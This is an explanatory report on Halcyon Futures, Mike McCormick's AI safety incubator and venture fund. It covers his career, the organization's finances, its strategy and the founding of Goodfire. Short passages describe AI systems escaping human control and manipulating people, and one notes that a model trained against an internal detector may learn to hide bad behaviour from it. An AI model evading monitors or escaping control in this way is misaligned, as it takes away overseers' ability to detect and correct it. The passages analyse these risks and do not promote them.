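# Halcyon Futures: Mike McCormick's incubator for AI safety organizations

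## What Halcyon is and who runs it

Halcyon Futures is a small American nonprofit that persuades accomplished founders, executives and officials to work on AI safety and helps them start organizations. Mike McCormick, a former venture capitalist, founded it and runs it from California. He later added a venture capital fund, Halcyon Ventures, which invests in companies working on AI safety. McCormick tends to use "Halcyon" to mean both.

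AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI, whether from misuse, accidents, or systems that humans can no longer control. In *Mike McCormick*, an October 2025 interview on The Delphi Podcast, McCormick gave examples of what worries him. A government could use AI to watch all its citizens, or an amateur could use it to help make a pandemic virus. AI already gives hackers more ways into companies and governments. In the longer term, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, could escape its makers' control.

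The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI and funds research on its risks, defines alignment as developing AI systems "that operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". Halcyon's interests extend well beyond alignment. It provides mentors for MATS, a fellowship program that trains AI safety researchers. MATS's page for applicants, *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*, also lists biosecurity (protection against dangerous organisms, natural or engineered) and cybersecurity. The suggested projects include screening orders for synthetic DNA, disinfecting air with ultraviolet light, and protecting AI models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Some of this work would be worth doing even if AI did not exist. McCormick told The Delphi Podcast that Halcyon was working on stockpiles of protective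 equipment. His reasoning was that a mask helps against a new virus however it was made.

Incubation means helping to create an organization, before it exists or just as it starts. The help can be money, a co-founder, advice or an introduction to the right person. Halcyon also aims to help leaders "take on senior roles at existing high-impact organizations", according to the mission statement in *Halcyon Futures Inc*, a Grantable profile that draws on US tax filings.

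When Halcyon provides money, it can make a grant or an investment. A grant recipient has to spend the money as agreed but owes nothing in return. An investor gets shares, which gain value if the company does and can become worthless if it fails. A policy group or charitable research institute has no shares to sell, so a venture fund cannot back it in the usual way. This limit was a major reason McCormick left venture capital.

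### From startups to grantmaking

McCormick went to college in Washington thinking he might work in policy. He got involved in startups instead, and according to The Org's *Mike McCormick*, he co-founded two businesses with classmates at Georgetown University. Around 2011 or 2012 he moved to San Francisco and worked on a couple more. Because of what he calls "startup ADD", he then set up Rubicon Venture Capital, an early-stage venture firm, so that he could work on a dozen or more companies at once. Zonebourse's *Mike McCormick* dates his time there to 2014–2016. He spent the following year at Comet Labs, a venture firm specializing in AI and robotics.

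In 2017 he joined GreatPoint Ventures, or GPV, a much larger San Francisco firm. MATS says it has "more than $1 billion" under management, while McCormick puts the figure at a "couple billion dollars now". His partners had been senior executives at companies like Oracle, and he remembers flying by private jet to talk to the head of Walmart. Much of his own investing was in healthcare. The Network Search's *Mike Mccormick*, a copy of his professional profile, credits him with leading a funding round for Sirona Medical, which makes software for radiologists. Radiology was also one of his examples in 2025 when he said that Silicon Valley, before ChatGPT, thought of AI narrowly as a way to build better software companies and had little interest in what it might do to society.

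He had been thinking about that bigger question since 2016 or 2017. He came to think that AI of human level or beyond could arrive within his lifetime, and that if it did, nothing in human history would compare. COVID then convinced him that people are bad at imagining a near future that differs much from the present. He was also interested in philanthropy before the pandemic, and in 2018 he joined Founders Pledge, whose members commit part of their earnings to charity.

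By 2022, McCormick had to choose between committing to GPV for the long run, as a future managing partner, and doing something else. He gave The Delphi Podcast several reasons for leaving. A partner at a firm with an investment committee has to convince everyone else, which he said gets hard when the idea is "offbeat", and a few of his proposals seem to have run into "a bit of a wall". He also thought investment was too narrow a tool for a global problem because it could not pay for policy work, research or public communication. He would have been the most junior partner, with the least credibility, and he wanted to build something of his own. He says he took a large pay cut to do it.

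He kept a role at GPV. According to his profile, he moved in 2022 from partner to venture partner, a looser role that usually means helping with deals from outside the core partnership. F4 Fund's list of GPV's team still includes him under that title.

### Two founding dates

Sources disagree about when Halcyon began. McCormick's profile at The Network Search lists him as its founder and chief executive from 2022, but the *Halcyon Futures* entry in Founder Lodge's database of startup deals includes a text written in his voice that begins "In 2023 I founded Halcyon".

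His account on the podcast explains the gap. He left GPV in 2022 and began making grants in AI security, AI safety and biosecurity, which led him to start Halcyon "two years ago", as he put it in October 2025. His MATS biography is consistent with this. It says he has "been focused on" grants, investments and new projects since 2022, work he could have begun before Halcyon existed.

Tax data also suggest that Halcyon Futures started in 2023. Grantable's data for the nonprofit begin that year, when it took in $3.57 million and spent only $141,458. About half of the spending was apparently the chief executive's pay, listed as $71,000 in Lucido Data's *Halcyon Futures Inc*, another database built on tax filings. Halcyon seems to have raised its first money that year and barely begun to use it. McCormick's profile lists a grant to him in 2023–2024 "to explore new models of entrepreneurial philanthropy",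 without naming the giver. He probably changed careers in 2022, and the source of the money he gave away between then and Halcyon's start is not public.

### A nonprofit and a fund

The nonprofit's legal name is Halcyon Futures Inc, and its address is in Santa Monica. It is funded by donations, and McCormick says the donors know they won't make a return.

In 2024, the latest year with public figures, Halcyon Futures took in $2.12 million, spent $1.71 million and ended the year with $3.35 million in assets, according to Grantable. Revenue was about 41% lower than in 2023. Lucido Data reports a 1% fall, which is inconsistent with those totals. Halcyon made three grants to other organizations, totaling $185,000: $100,000 to the Center for New Data in Atlanta, $65,000 to Clarity AI Research in Sacramento and $20,000 to Manifold for Charity in San Francisco. Pay and benefits for the two salaried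 people in the filing came to about $478,000. Neither database breaks down the remaining $1 million or so, which may include grants to individuals, retreats, contractors and office costs.

Even the names of the three recipients may not show who ultimately used the money, because small projects often have an established charity receive funds for them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grant recommendations list the Center for New Data as the receiving charity for at least one group, Poseidon Research.

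Halcyon's donors are not public. Whether it has to disclose them depends on which version of Form 990, the annual tax return for American nonprofits, it files. Grantable lists a 990-PF, the return for private foundations, which must disclose their large contributors. Lucido Data lists the ordinary Form 990 filed by public charities, which can keep theirs private. Halcyon more likely files the ordinary form, because Grantable's entry leaves blank the payout figures that a private foundation would have to report. Halcyon is not among the recipients in the 2025 and 2026 rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a well-known funder of AI safety that distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and lately from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

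Halcyon Ventures, which McCormick's profile dates to 2025, works like any other venture fund. Its limited partners put up the money and hope for a profit, and its general partner chooses the investments. McCormick is the only general partner, so he doesn't need an investment committee's approval. He told The Delphi Podcast that at GPV, convincing a company's chief executive took 20% of the effort of a deal, and convincing the investment committee took the other 80%. He says, without naming them, that all the fund's limited partners care about its mission, and that it appeals strongly to a few people but not to most.

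The legal connection between the two entities is not public either, and it matters more than the names. Venture firms often employ a "platform team" to help their companies find staff, customers and contacts. McCormick says one could almost think of the nonprofit as the fund's platform team. It had spent two years getting to know AI laboratories, researchers, lawmakers and potential customers, and he says "the fund really benefits from that". The arrangement is efficient, but it also means that donors who gave up any return have paid for relationships from which private investors may profit. A donor would want to know whether the fund pays the nonprofit for this, shares profits with it or splits the cost of staff, and Halcyon has not made that public.

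### Staff

Ross Matican, whose title is "Investor & Grantmaker", works on investments and incubations in cyber defense, biosecurity, and the verification and control of the most advanced AI. According to MATS, he was previously a technology reporter at The Information, then founded Tailwinds, a marketing consultancy for young AI companies, and then worked at Bessemer Venture Partners.

Shelby Summerfield was the full-time head of operations in 2024, with a salary of $153,662. McCormick's salary that year was $283,181, or $306,214 with benefits and other compensation. Lucido Data places this between the 75th and 90th percentiles for chief executives of grantmaking and philanthropic organizations in California. Max Henderson, the secretary, and Kellie Liket, a director, were unpaid and each worked about an hour a week, according to the same tax data.

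Nick Raushenbush is operating partner at Halcyon, according to his MATS profile. He is close to the type of person Halcyon was set up to attract. He co-founded Shogun, a software company that raised $115 million and reached a valuation of $575 million, and he has invested in more than 50 startups and early-stage funds.

It is uncertain how many people work at Halcyon now. In October 2025 McCormick said "it's me and two others" and immediately afterwards said he had three employees. Four people, including him, have had known working roles since 2024, but nothing confirms that all four work there at the same time. The MATS page introducing Halcyon's mentors lists only Matican and McCormick, but Raushenbush could still work there without being a mentor. The staff is tiny compared with Halcyon's contact database, which contains thousands of people. Halcyon wanted a MATS fellow to match them with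 companies it backs.

### Advisers

McCormick says he is not an AI researcher and relies on technical advisers. On the podcast, he described an advisory board that includes people who lead alignment research at Anthropic and cybersecurity at Google DeepMind, founders of the UK AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), and a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator. He did not name them.

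Kidd, the only adviser whose name is confirmed, fits none of those descriptions. He co-leads MATS, has a doctorate in physics, and lists Halcyon Futures among his advisory positions, so Halcyon and MATS have ties in both directions. McCormick says he relies on the board a lot, especially when he is stuck on an investment, but its members only advise. As the sole general partner, he makes the decision.

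### Other organizations with the same name

Several unrelated organizations are also called Halcyon. The easiest to confuse with McCormick's is in Washington. Halcyon's *Daniel Barker* describes it as an incubator and investor in "impact-driven startups", and it also has a Halcyon Fund, according to Georgetown University's *Dahna Goldstein*. One company called Halcyon sells ransomware protection, and another sells energy data.

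The database Founder Lodge wrongly lists Halcyon Futures as having raised $4.2 million in January 2026 in a pre-seed round, a company's first outside funding. Asymmetric Security, a cybersecurity startup, raised that money; Halcyon is a nonprofit and has no shares to sell in such a round.

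## Why McCormick puts experienced leaders first

McCormick ended his October 2025 interview on The Delphi Podcast by saying that his reason for starting Halcyon "was much more about talent than money". He didn't set out his reasoning formally, but it comes to roughly this:

1. AI that can do most human work, or far more, may arrive soon enough that the world should prepare now.
2. It will bring grave risks along with its benefits.
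3. The world puts far too little money and talent into reducing those risks.
4. Excellent leaders attract both money and staff, so a field that gets the leaders will get the rest.
5. Such leaders rarely stay in AI safety, because they don't find people like themselves there.

Conclusion: the place to start is with leaders, and the way to recruit them is to surround them with peers.

Most people in AI safety would accept some version of premises 1 to 3. Halcyon's strategy depends on premises 4 and 5, which are more open to dispute.

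### How likely and how bad

McCormick sees "a pretty good chance" that scaling up existing methods will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines, following OpenAI, as AI that can do the majority of economically valuable work. If existing methods fall short, he thinks the money invested in AI may lead to a new one, or the new one may be so exotic that it takes decades to find. He also lists things that could slow AI down. Data centers need permits, workers and electricity, and hospitals still employ radiologists years after AI matched them at some diagnoses. But he would want to prepare even if there were only a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within 25 years.

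McCormick fears some risks that are already here, and he said OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge this about viruses. He thought a chatbot might give a scientifically competent person real help with making a bioweapon, though he didn't think just anyone could make one this way. Other developers may also be less careful than Anthropic. Cyberattacks get easier too, because an AI agent that does an employee's job needs that employee's access to code and private data. To illustrate loss of control, he asked listeners to imagine an alien with an IQ of 1,000 that can copy itself endlessly and is good at manipulating people. He considers loss of control possible but doesn't think his argument depends on it.

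McCormick is much less confident than he used to be that a small AI disaster would prompt the world to act in time, which is a reason to build defenses beforehand. About a year into COVID, he told a friend who is a major biosecurity funder that governments must now be investing heavily in pandemic prevention. The friend called him naive. People were sick of the subject, and it had become a partisan fight in the US.

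McCormick compared AI risk to an approaching asteroid. If astronomers at a conference put the chance of a devastating impact at 10% or 20%, you would alert the government, and you might want the world to spend 10% of its GDP on stopping it. He guessed that 30 random employees of Anthropic or OpenAI would give a wide range of answers about AI, but that a typical one might be a 20% chance of catastrophic consequences within a decade. The host had heard about the same at an Anthropic happy hour, though neither man's figure came from a survey.

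The asteroid comparison is weaker than it sounds. Astronomers can calculate an orbit with methods they have checked against many earlier orbits, but no one has a tested way to calculate the danger from AI. Lab employees know the technology well, but the people most afraid of it may have refused to work at the labs. AI could also bring benefits, which an asteroid would not. Still, McCormick asked only for a dramatic increase from a low base, and a risk well below 20% would justify that.

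### How little the world spends on safety

McCormick said spending on AI risk was less than a hundredth, maybe a thousandth, of spending on AI capabilities. Recent figures support the first estimate better than the second.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists the field's main donors. Its figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026, with some money counted twice where one funder gives through another. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts five tech companies' infrastructure spending at up to $828 billion for 2026, or about $460 for every dollar expected in safety donations that year.

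This comparison probably overstates the gap. Much of the infrastructure serves existing customers, and if only a fifth of the money went toward more capable AI, the ratio would be about 90 to 1. The donation total also excludes government spending and the AI companies' own safety teams. Those teams may not add much, since Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

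Getting a ratio near a thousandth requires counting safety work more narrowly. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) put the combined 2025 budget of 11 major US safety organizations at $133 million, less than the leading labs spend in a day, or less than 1/365 of their annual spending. But that total leaves out most of what donors gave that year.

### The missing peers

McCormick traces the AI safety community to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good, and to the rationalists of Berkeley, who prize careful reasoning and worried about AI early. He has friends in both groups. But he said that when a 40-year-old who has started and run a big company goes to an AI safety conference, everyone there seems to be 23 and "a little quirky". The visitor isn't sure what to make of them, finds no one who feels like a peer, and gradually stops taking part.

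His remedy draws on René Girard, a French thinker popular in Silicon Valley, who believed that people learn what to want by imitating others. McCormick says few successful people will be "the first weirdo to jump in the pool", but many will follow someone they respect. So Halcyon might introduce a founder to someone who has sold a company to Google for half a billion dollars and now cares about AI risk, or to a billionaire who has become a prominent donor in the field. McCormick thinks these introductions matter more than Halcyon's money, and most of the people it works with have not received a grant.

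McCormick draws mostly on his own observations and experience, including his search for "my people" when he was thinking of leaving venture capital. Others have also found it hard to move into AI safety. In *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience called it the most complicated career change they had made.

They may have found it hard for a different reason, though. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* cites "countless stories" of mid-career professionals who want to break into the field but can't. A comment on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* blames "tribalism", meaning that organizations strongly prefer to hire people already in the field. If that is the main obstacle, dinners with billionaires won't remove it, and employers would have to change how they hire. Halcyon's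 approach can help founders, who don't need anyone to hire them, but it does less for an experienced manager who wants a job.

### Slow down or speed up, centralize or decentralize

At a retreat for about 20 leaders in AI and AI security, Halcyon drew a two-by-two grid on the floor. One axis ran from slowing AI down to speeding it up, and the other from centralizing it to decentralizing it. Everyone had to stand where they thought the world should be.

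McCormick finds the choice hard and says his own position on the grid shifts. Slowing down gives society time to prepare, but it may also let a dictatorship catch up. Giving one owner control of superintelligence could lead to a permanent surveillance state, but making it almost free for everyone would also give it to anyone who wants to make a virus. He thinks society should probably aim for a stable balance among several powerful developers, somewhat like the balance between nuclear powers.

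Since he can't settle the question, he looks for projects that would be worth having in any of the four corners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* takes a similar approach, recommending policies that would hold up across a range of AI futures.

Stockpiled masks and other protective equipment, which Halcyon has worked on, are a good example. They are most valuable if AI advances fast and anyone can run a powerful model, because some users will have bad intentions and no company can cut all of them off. If AI advances fast under a single owner, the owner can screen users and block dangerous requests. But a thief who copies the model escapes those controls, and the owner might also release a virus.

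If AI is decentralized but advances slowly, nobody can recall the open models that people have already downloaded, but there is at least more time to fill the warehouses. The case for masks is weakest when AI is both slow and centralized, because AI then adds least to the danger. Even then, the next pandemic could come from nature or a laboratory accident.

Masks pass the test, but a project can be worth having in every corner of the grid without being the best use of money in any of them. Masks don't stop hackers or a superintelligence. Projects closer to AI have more trouble passing. Halcyon has invested in a company, still secret in October 2025, building military-grade secure data centers that use gigawatts of power. Someone in the "slow down" half of the grid might see this mainly as a lot more computing power for AI. McCormick's best answer would be that a stolen model also speeds up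 the race by helping whoever was behind.

The search for such projects fits his sympathy for defensive acceleration, the view that people should develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed it as a middle way between stopping technology and building everything as fast as possible. McCormick called it "a pretty good distillation of what we care about". He says he is not a Luddite and shares the techno-optimists' wish for more growth and invention.

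### China and the case for a pause

McCormick thinks slowing down, which made up half the grid, is more or less impossible now. He granted that a pause might give the world time to prepare but called it "totally not feasible". In his view, Congress wouldn't pass a law requiring one, and even if it did, China and other developers would carry on. The labs have too much money at stake, and governments will soon see AI as a decisive military technology.

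He has some sympathy for the view that the US has to win. That view is strongest if there is a "fast takeoff", in which AI gets good enough at AI research to improve itself and the leading country gains a permanent advantage. Without a fast takeoff, he expects an endless contest, like cybersecurity. His hope for a balance among several developers fits the endless contest much better, since a fast takeoff might leave only one developer.

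People who want a pause can accept most of what he says about a purely American one. They want an agreement that also binds China, an idea that Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) explored with Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Supporters argue that a mistake with superintelligence might be impossible to undo, so it is worth waiting until someone knows how to make it safe. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research nonprofit Resolution, told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026 that he expects a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. He and Reed also discussed whether governments should slow AI development until researchers know which safety methods to trust.

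McCormick's theory of imitation gives advocates of a pause an argument. If people avoid unusual moves until someone they respect makes one, governments may do the same, and then a pause stays infeasible partly because respected people keep calling it that.

McCormick's best reply is that any agreement would need tools to check who is complying, and someone has to build them. Halcyon's list of project ideas for MATS fellows includes monitoring large clusters of AI chips, which inspectors would need.

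### Are leaders what the field lacks?

Ryan Kidd, the MATS co-leader who advises Halcyon, makes a similar case in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). He wants the field to grow 10- to 100-fold in eight years, but says the number of researchers is growing only 25% a year, which would amount to about sixfold growth over that period. Kidd argues that only new organizations and training programs can close the gap, and that the field discourages people from starting them by giving researchers more status. He adds that the cautious, theoretical people who worry most about AI are rarely inclined to start companies. Kidd acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he founded such an organization himself.

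Money has become easier to find. The funder bulletin estimates that donations will more than triple between 2025 and 2026, and it lists two staff at the OpenAI Foundation to handle an expected $250 million in AI safety grants. These figures support McCormick's view that people are scarcer than money, but the people in short supply aren't necessarily founders. Funders need people who can judge proposals, and existing organizations struggle to find the research managers and heads of operations they need to grow. No one seems to have published systematic data on whether founders are scarcer than people for these other roles.

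A more basic objection is that a good leader from another industry may lead people in the wrong direction. In business, customers soon tell a founder that a product is bad, but a safety nonprofit hears mostly from donors and AI labs, who may be wrong themselves. One commenter on Kidd's post thought that the best safety organizations came from people who had also written a lot and worked out their own understanding of the problem. Kidd had praised seven organizations that Halcyon helped launch, but the commenter was "a lot more pessimistic about all of these" and offered to bet on how they would look in five years.

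Another reader, commenting on the LessWrong post *AI safety undervalues founders*, was happy for newcomers to start organizations with a co-founder who knew the field, but struggled to think of an organization that had gone well without one. Requiring such a co-founder seems a sensible condition to put on premise 4. An experienced executive can probably raise money and hire well, but needs someone to help choose the research. Halcyon introduces newcomers to leading AI researchers, so its approach can meet the condition if the newcomers listen to them.

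Premise 4 also works better for companies than for charities. A single funder, Coefficient Giving, accounts for more than half of the donations expected in 2026, so a charismatic nonprofit leader may only win money that would have gone to another safety group, while a founder who persuades venture capitalists brings in money the field would not otherwise have had. But a company needs something to sell, and much of the work that McCormick left venture capital to support has no customers.

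### Do safety companies speed AI up?

McCormick told The Delphi Podcast that safety and security are "prerequisites to deployment". A hospital that fears leaks or lawsuits won't give an AI agent access to its records, and a company that calms those fears can charge for doing so. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* compares this to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that helps the internet economy grow, and warns that without similar protection, "the acceleration everyone wants will stall".

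McCormick described a loop in which useful AI products earn money, the money attracts investment, and the investment pays for more powerful AI. A safety company that brings in new customers speeds up that loop. Recruiting people to AI safety can also speed it up. One LessWrong commenter had helped at workshops meant to recruit people to the field, and the clearest result they could remember was a participant who left an unrelated job to work on making OpenAI's models more capable.

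In McCormick's defense, customers are going to buy AI anyway, and one more safety startup can add very little to a buildout worth hundreds of billions of dollars, while the protection it provides might be hard to get elsewhere. This argument is good for a company whose product prevents serious harm but poor for one that mainly reassures buyers. Masks and DNA screening don't make AI easier to sell, so they don't raise this concern.

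## How Halcyon helps a leader start an organization

McCormick told The Delphi Podcast that Halcyon finds very talented people and helps "Sherpa" them into work on AI safety. He looks for people who have founded a big company, run a large team at one, or held a senior post in government or academia. He ended the interview by inviting listeners who fit that description to get in touch.

A leader usually needs advice first. They may be worried about AI but not know whether to start a company, start a nonprofit or, in McCormick's words, "sit in a cave and meditate on this for a few months". Halcyon has advised more than 100 people on moving into AI safety, according to Granted AI, a search site for grants.

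If money is keeping the person in their job, Halcyon can offer a career transition grant to support them while they explore what to do, before they have a project. Most people don't get one, because they are already rich or can change jobs quickly without help. The size of Halcyon's grants is not public. For comparison, BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI risk, offers $20,000 to $200,000 for a career transition and has awarded $5.3 million across 84 grants, or about $63,000 each (*Grants*).

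The newcomer then meets AI researchers, other founders and sometimes a future co-founder through retreats and introductions. By this stage they may have an idea, and they have to decide whether it should be a nonprofit or a company. McCormick says he doesn't mind which, as long as the project is ambitious. Halcyon's nonprofit can make founding grants to nonprofits, and its fund can buy shares in companies. McCormick wants to be a company's first investor and the one who cares most about its mission.

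Halcyon can keep helping after that. Granted AI lists operational support and "board participation" among the help offered by Halcyon, which also looks for staff for the organizations it backs. Few people need every step, and McCormick calls the time between meeting someone through the nonprofit and investing in their company "totally bespoke".

### Goodfire

McCormick's main example is Goodfire, a San Francisco company that studies what happens inside AI models. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, previously ran RippleMatch, a recruiting software company backed by Goldman Sachs. According to McCormick, Ho was still running RippleMatch when he began to worry, around 2022 or 2023, about what AI would do to society. McCormick asked whether he would quit if Halcyon made career transition grants to him and to RippleMatch's head of AI. Ho said yes, spoke to his board and left.

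The colleague was Dan Balsam, whose former title appears in South Park Commons' *Goodfire*. Halcyon then held a retreat where the two met leading AI researchers, and they came across mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Contrary Research, which profiles private technology companies, dates Goodfire's founding to June 2024.

McCormick's version leaves out the third founder, Tom McGrath, who had started the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Ho and Balsam knew how to build a company and McGrath knew the science, which is the combination the LessWrong commenter who doubted newcomers had asked for. It is not public whether Halcyon introduced McGrath to the other two.

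Goodfire's announcements are compatible with McCormick's account but don't mention Halcyon. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) lists seven investment firms, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners, and "several notable angels" (individuals who invest their own money). McCormick says "we invested in the seed", but he dates Halcyon Ventures to 2025, after the round closed. His profile at The Network Search lists Goodfire under a heading that mixes the fund's investments with "previous investments". He may have been one of the angels, or the money may have come through another entity.

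The early support that Goodfire does mention came from South Park Commons, a San Francisco community for people deciding what to build next. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes the company working there for months in a windowless room. South Park Commons also invested in Goodfire and lists it among its companies. Startups often have several early helpers, and funding announcements tend to name the investors rather than whoever persuaded the founder to quit a job. Still, the evidence for the most important part of McCormick's account, that the grants got Ho to leave RippleMatch, is his own word.

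### What Goodfire makes and where it stands

A language model stores more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call this superposition. Goodfire untangles these concepts partly with sparse autoencoders, according to Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite the model's internal activity as a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label a feature by looking at which texts activate it. They can then turn the feature up or down and see whether the model's answers change as expected from the label.

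Goodfire sells this as a way to understand a model, correct it and monitor it in use. The company says it halved how often one language model made things up by using signals from inside the model during training. In September 2026, the nonprofit AI lab Ai2 described how Goodfire had used Ai2's open training data to trace unwanted behavior to individual training examples and test fixes. Goodfire also applies its tools to scientific models. It found a new class of possible markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease by studying a model trained on epigenetic data (chemical marks that affect which genes are active).

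Using these tools in training is risky. If developers reward a model for not setting off an internal detector, the model may learn to behave better, or it may learn to represent the bad behavior in a way the detector misses. In that case, developers can no longer rely on the detector to reveal the behavior, and they may not know it.

Experts also disagree about how far this science can go. McGrath's former team at DeepMind has moved away from it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a shift from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argued the opposite in an October 2026 post. He had re-examined a neuron in an old image-recognition model that responded to both cars and cats, which had long been taken as a sign that the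 model was hopelessly tangled. He concluded that the neuron was detecting a V shape common to both.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) collected reactions to the post. One researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Even if Hilton is right, Goodfire's tools can be useful for tasks that don't require understanding the whole model, such as finding a bad training example. Proving that a model has no hidden aims would probably require that fuller understanding.

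Goodfire announced its $50 million Series A less than a year after its founding, in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Menlo Ventures led the round, and Anthropic took part. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) dates the next round to February 5, 2026. That round valued the company at $1.25 billion. Goodfire's three rounds add up to $207 million.

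OpenAI then considered buying Goodfire. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. They discussed a price at least four times Goodfire's February valuation.

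OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names Goodfire as one of four outside groups that will evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of its models from inside the company. Goodfire is now assessing a lab that recently considered buying it, though OpenAI's rules for the assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

### How the fund chooses founders

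Halcyon Ventures mostly backs companies raising their first or second round. McCormick estimated that by October 2025, a quarter to a third of its investments had come through the nonprofit's career-change work. He says he knows those founders for more than a year before investing. He can't wait that long with every founder, because after a year a good startup is already raising its Series A. He is suspicious of founders who arrive with rival offers and a 48-hour deadline, though he thinks some are just inexperienced and insecure.

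McCormick said in 2025 that he makes the final decision as the sole general partner. More people may be involved now, since MATS tells prospective fellows that they will share a Slack channel with "all 3 partners: Mike, Nick, and Charlie". Nick is presumably Nick Raushenbush, the operating partner. However, "partner" can be a title without a vote on investments.

The first of McCormick's two main tests is whether the founder is unusually well suited to the problem. He assumes that 25 other people have already had the same good idea, and asks why this person should be the one to carry it out. For example, only a few people have built computer systems that can keep out a hostile government, and most of them did so at US intelligence agencies or a handful of contractors. If a 25-year-old former product manager at Google proposes to build a military-grade data center, McCormick won't automatically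 refuse, but he would much rather back someone who spent 20 years protecting American infrastructure.

The second test is whether the founder cares about the mission or just wants to build the next billion-dollar company. This is hard to judge, because good founders work out what an investor wants to hear. McCormick is even a little reluctant to describe his views in public, in case founders repeat them back to him. So he looks for sacrifices he can verify that a founder has already made, such as giving up an easy path to money and prestige.

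McCormick also likes founders who take an interest in how their company will be governed. A founder who cares about safety may, several funding rounds later, face investors who mainly want growth. He gave two examples of how a company can protect itself against this pressure. It can become a public benefit corporation, as Goodfire did, which legally commits it to a social purpose alongside profit. It can also appoint independent directors with a long record of caring about social consequences.

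In October 2025 McCormick said that Halcyon had just finished a study of such mechanisms and would release it soon, but Halcyon does not appear to have published it.

Other work suggests that both of his examples, benefit corporations and mission-minded directors, are weaker than they look. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, has argued that benefit corporations rely on statements of purpose, directors' duties and disclosure, which will do little to stop a company that treats the public interest as a pretext. Governance Intelligence, a corporate governance publication, reported on a paper in which Fried and Reiter warn that boards of protected "mission guardians" can destabilize a company if nobody can hold them to account. A founder who wants to keep a safety company on mission therefore has to give someone enough power to resist the investors, and have a way to remove that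 person if they misuse it.

### The MATS fellowship

Halcyon's stream in the MATS fellowship reaches people at an earlier stage. It is based in the San Francisco Bay Area and covers AI safety and alignment, biosecurity, and critical cybersecurity. Fellows bring a rough idea and can choose their direction. MATS says they shouldn't need a refined pitch, but they do have to build something. Halcyon wants strong technical skills or expertise in one of the three fields, experience with a usable product, and a willingness to change course. Fellows have scheduled 45-minute meetings with the mentors every other week.

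A good engineer who has never run an organization could meet these requirements, so Halcyon doesn't only work with established leaders. Its mentors can teach a young engineer how to start an organization, whereas an experienced executive mostly needs to learn about AI.

Halcyon's top priority for generalist fellows is a project that would match people in its contact database with its portfolio companies and other priorities in its network. Applicants need at least five years' experience in recruiting, human resources or similar work. Familiarity with AI safety, biosecurity or cybersecurity is a major plus but not required. The project has no public results yet. If it works, it could help experienced managers who want a job in AI safety but don't want to found an organization.

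### Where the process can fail

The most obvious weakness is how much depends on McCormick's judgment. He admits that when he turns against a founder, the reason is often "just like the vibe", which he called unscientific and maybe unfair. Founders who constantly drop names or are always selling put him off. One founder told him every week for six weeks that the funding round would close the next week. These are decent reasons for distrust, but a founder without these faults can still be wrong about AI safety. A committee might catch more of these mistakes but also reject the offbeat ideas that McCormick left GPV to pursue. Companies get a second check when other investors study them, but a nonprofit that gets its first grant from Halcyon may not get one until the money runs out.

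Halcyon's grants also make it harder to judge people's commitment by what they give up. Leaving a good job is weaker evidence of commitment when a grant makes up for part of the loss. Ho presumably still gave up a lot, since he was running a successful company. But for someone whose career had stalled, a grant to explore AI risk could be the best offer available. McCormick would learn more from what such a person does in the following year than from the resignation.

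The combination of nonprofit and fund creates a more serious problem. Donors paid for the grants that gave Ho and Balsam time to find an idea, and McCormick says "we" then invested in their company. The ownership of that stake is not public. If the nonprofit owns it, any profit can pay for more grants, but if McCormick or private investors own it, they may gain from an opportunity that charitable money helped create.

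Another, subtler risk is that a founder with a grant from Halcyon may feel obliged to let the fund invest, or that McCormick may start to prefer ideas that can become companies. It is reassuring that he says he has no preference between nonprofits and companies, and that most of the fund's investments did not begin with career-change support. But a donor can't tell from outside how often a promising nonprofit became a company because the fund could invest in it.

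American law bars a charity from operating for the private benefit of its insiders. Halcyon probably files the ordinary Form 990, on which charities report whether they have a written conflict-of-interest policy. The form would not show whether such a policy covers a founder who receives a grant one year and an investment the next. There are no known published safeguards specific to Halcyon, such as a rule separating grant decisions from investments or a promise to share the fund's profits with the nonprofit.

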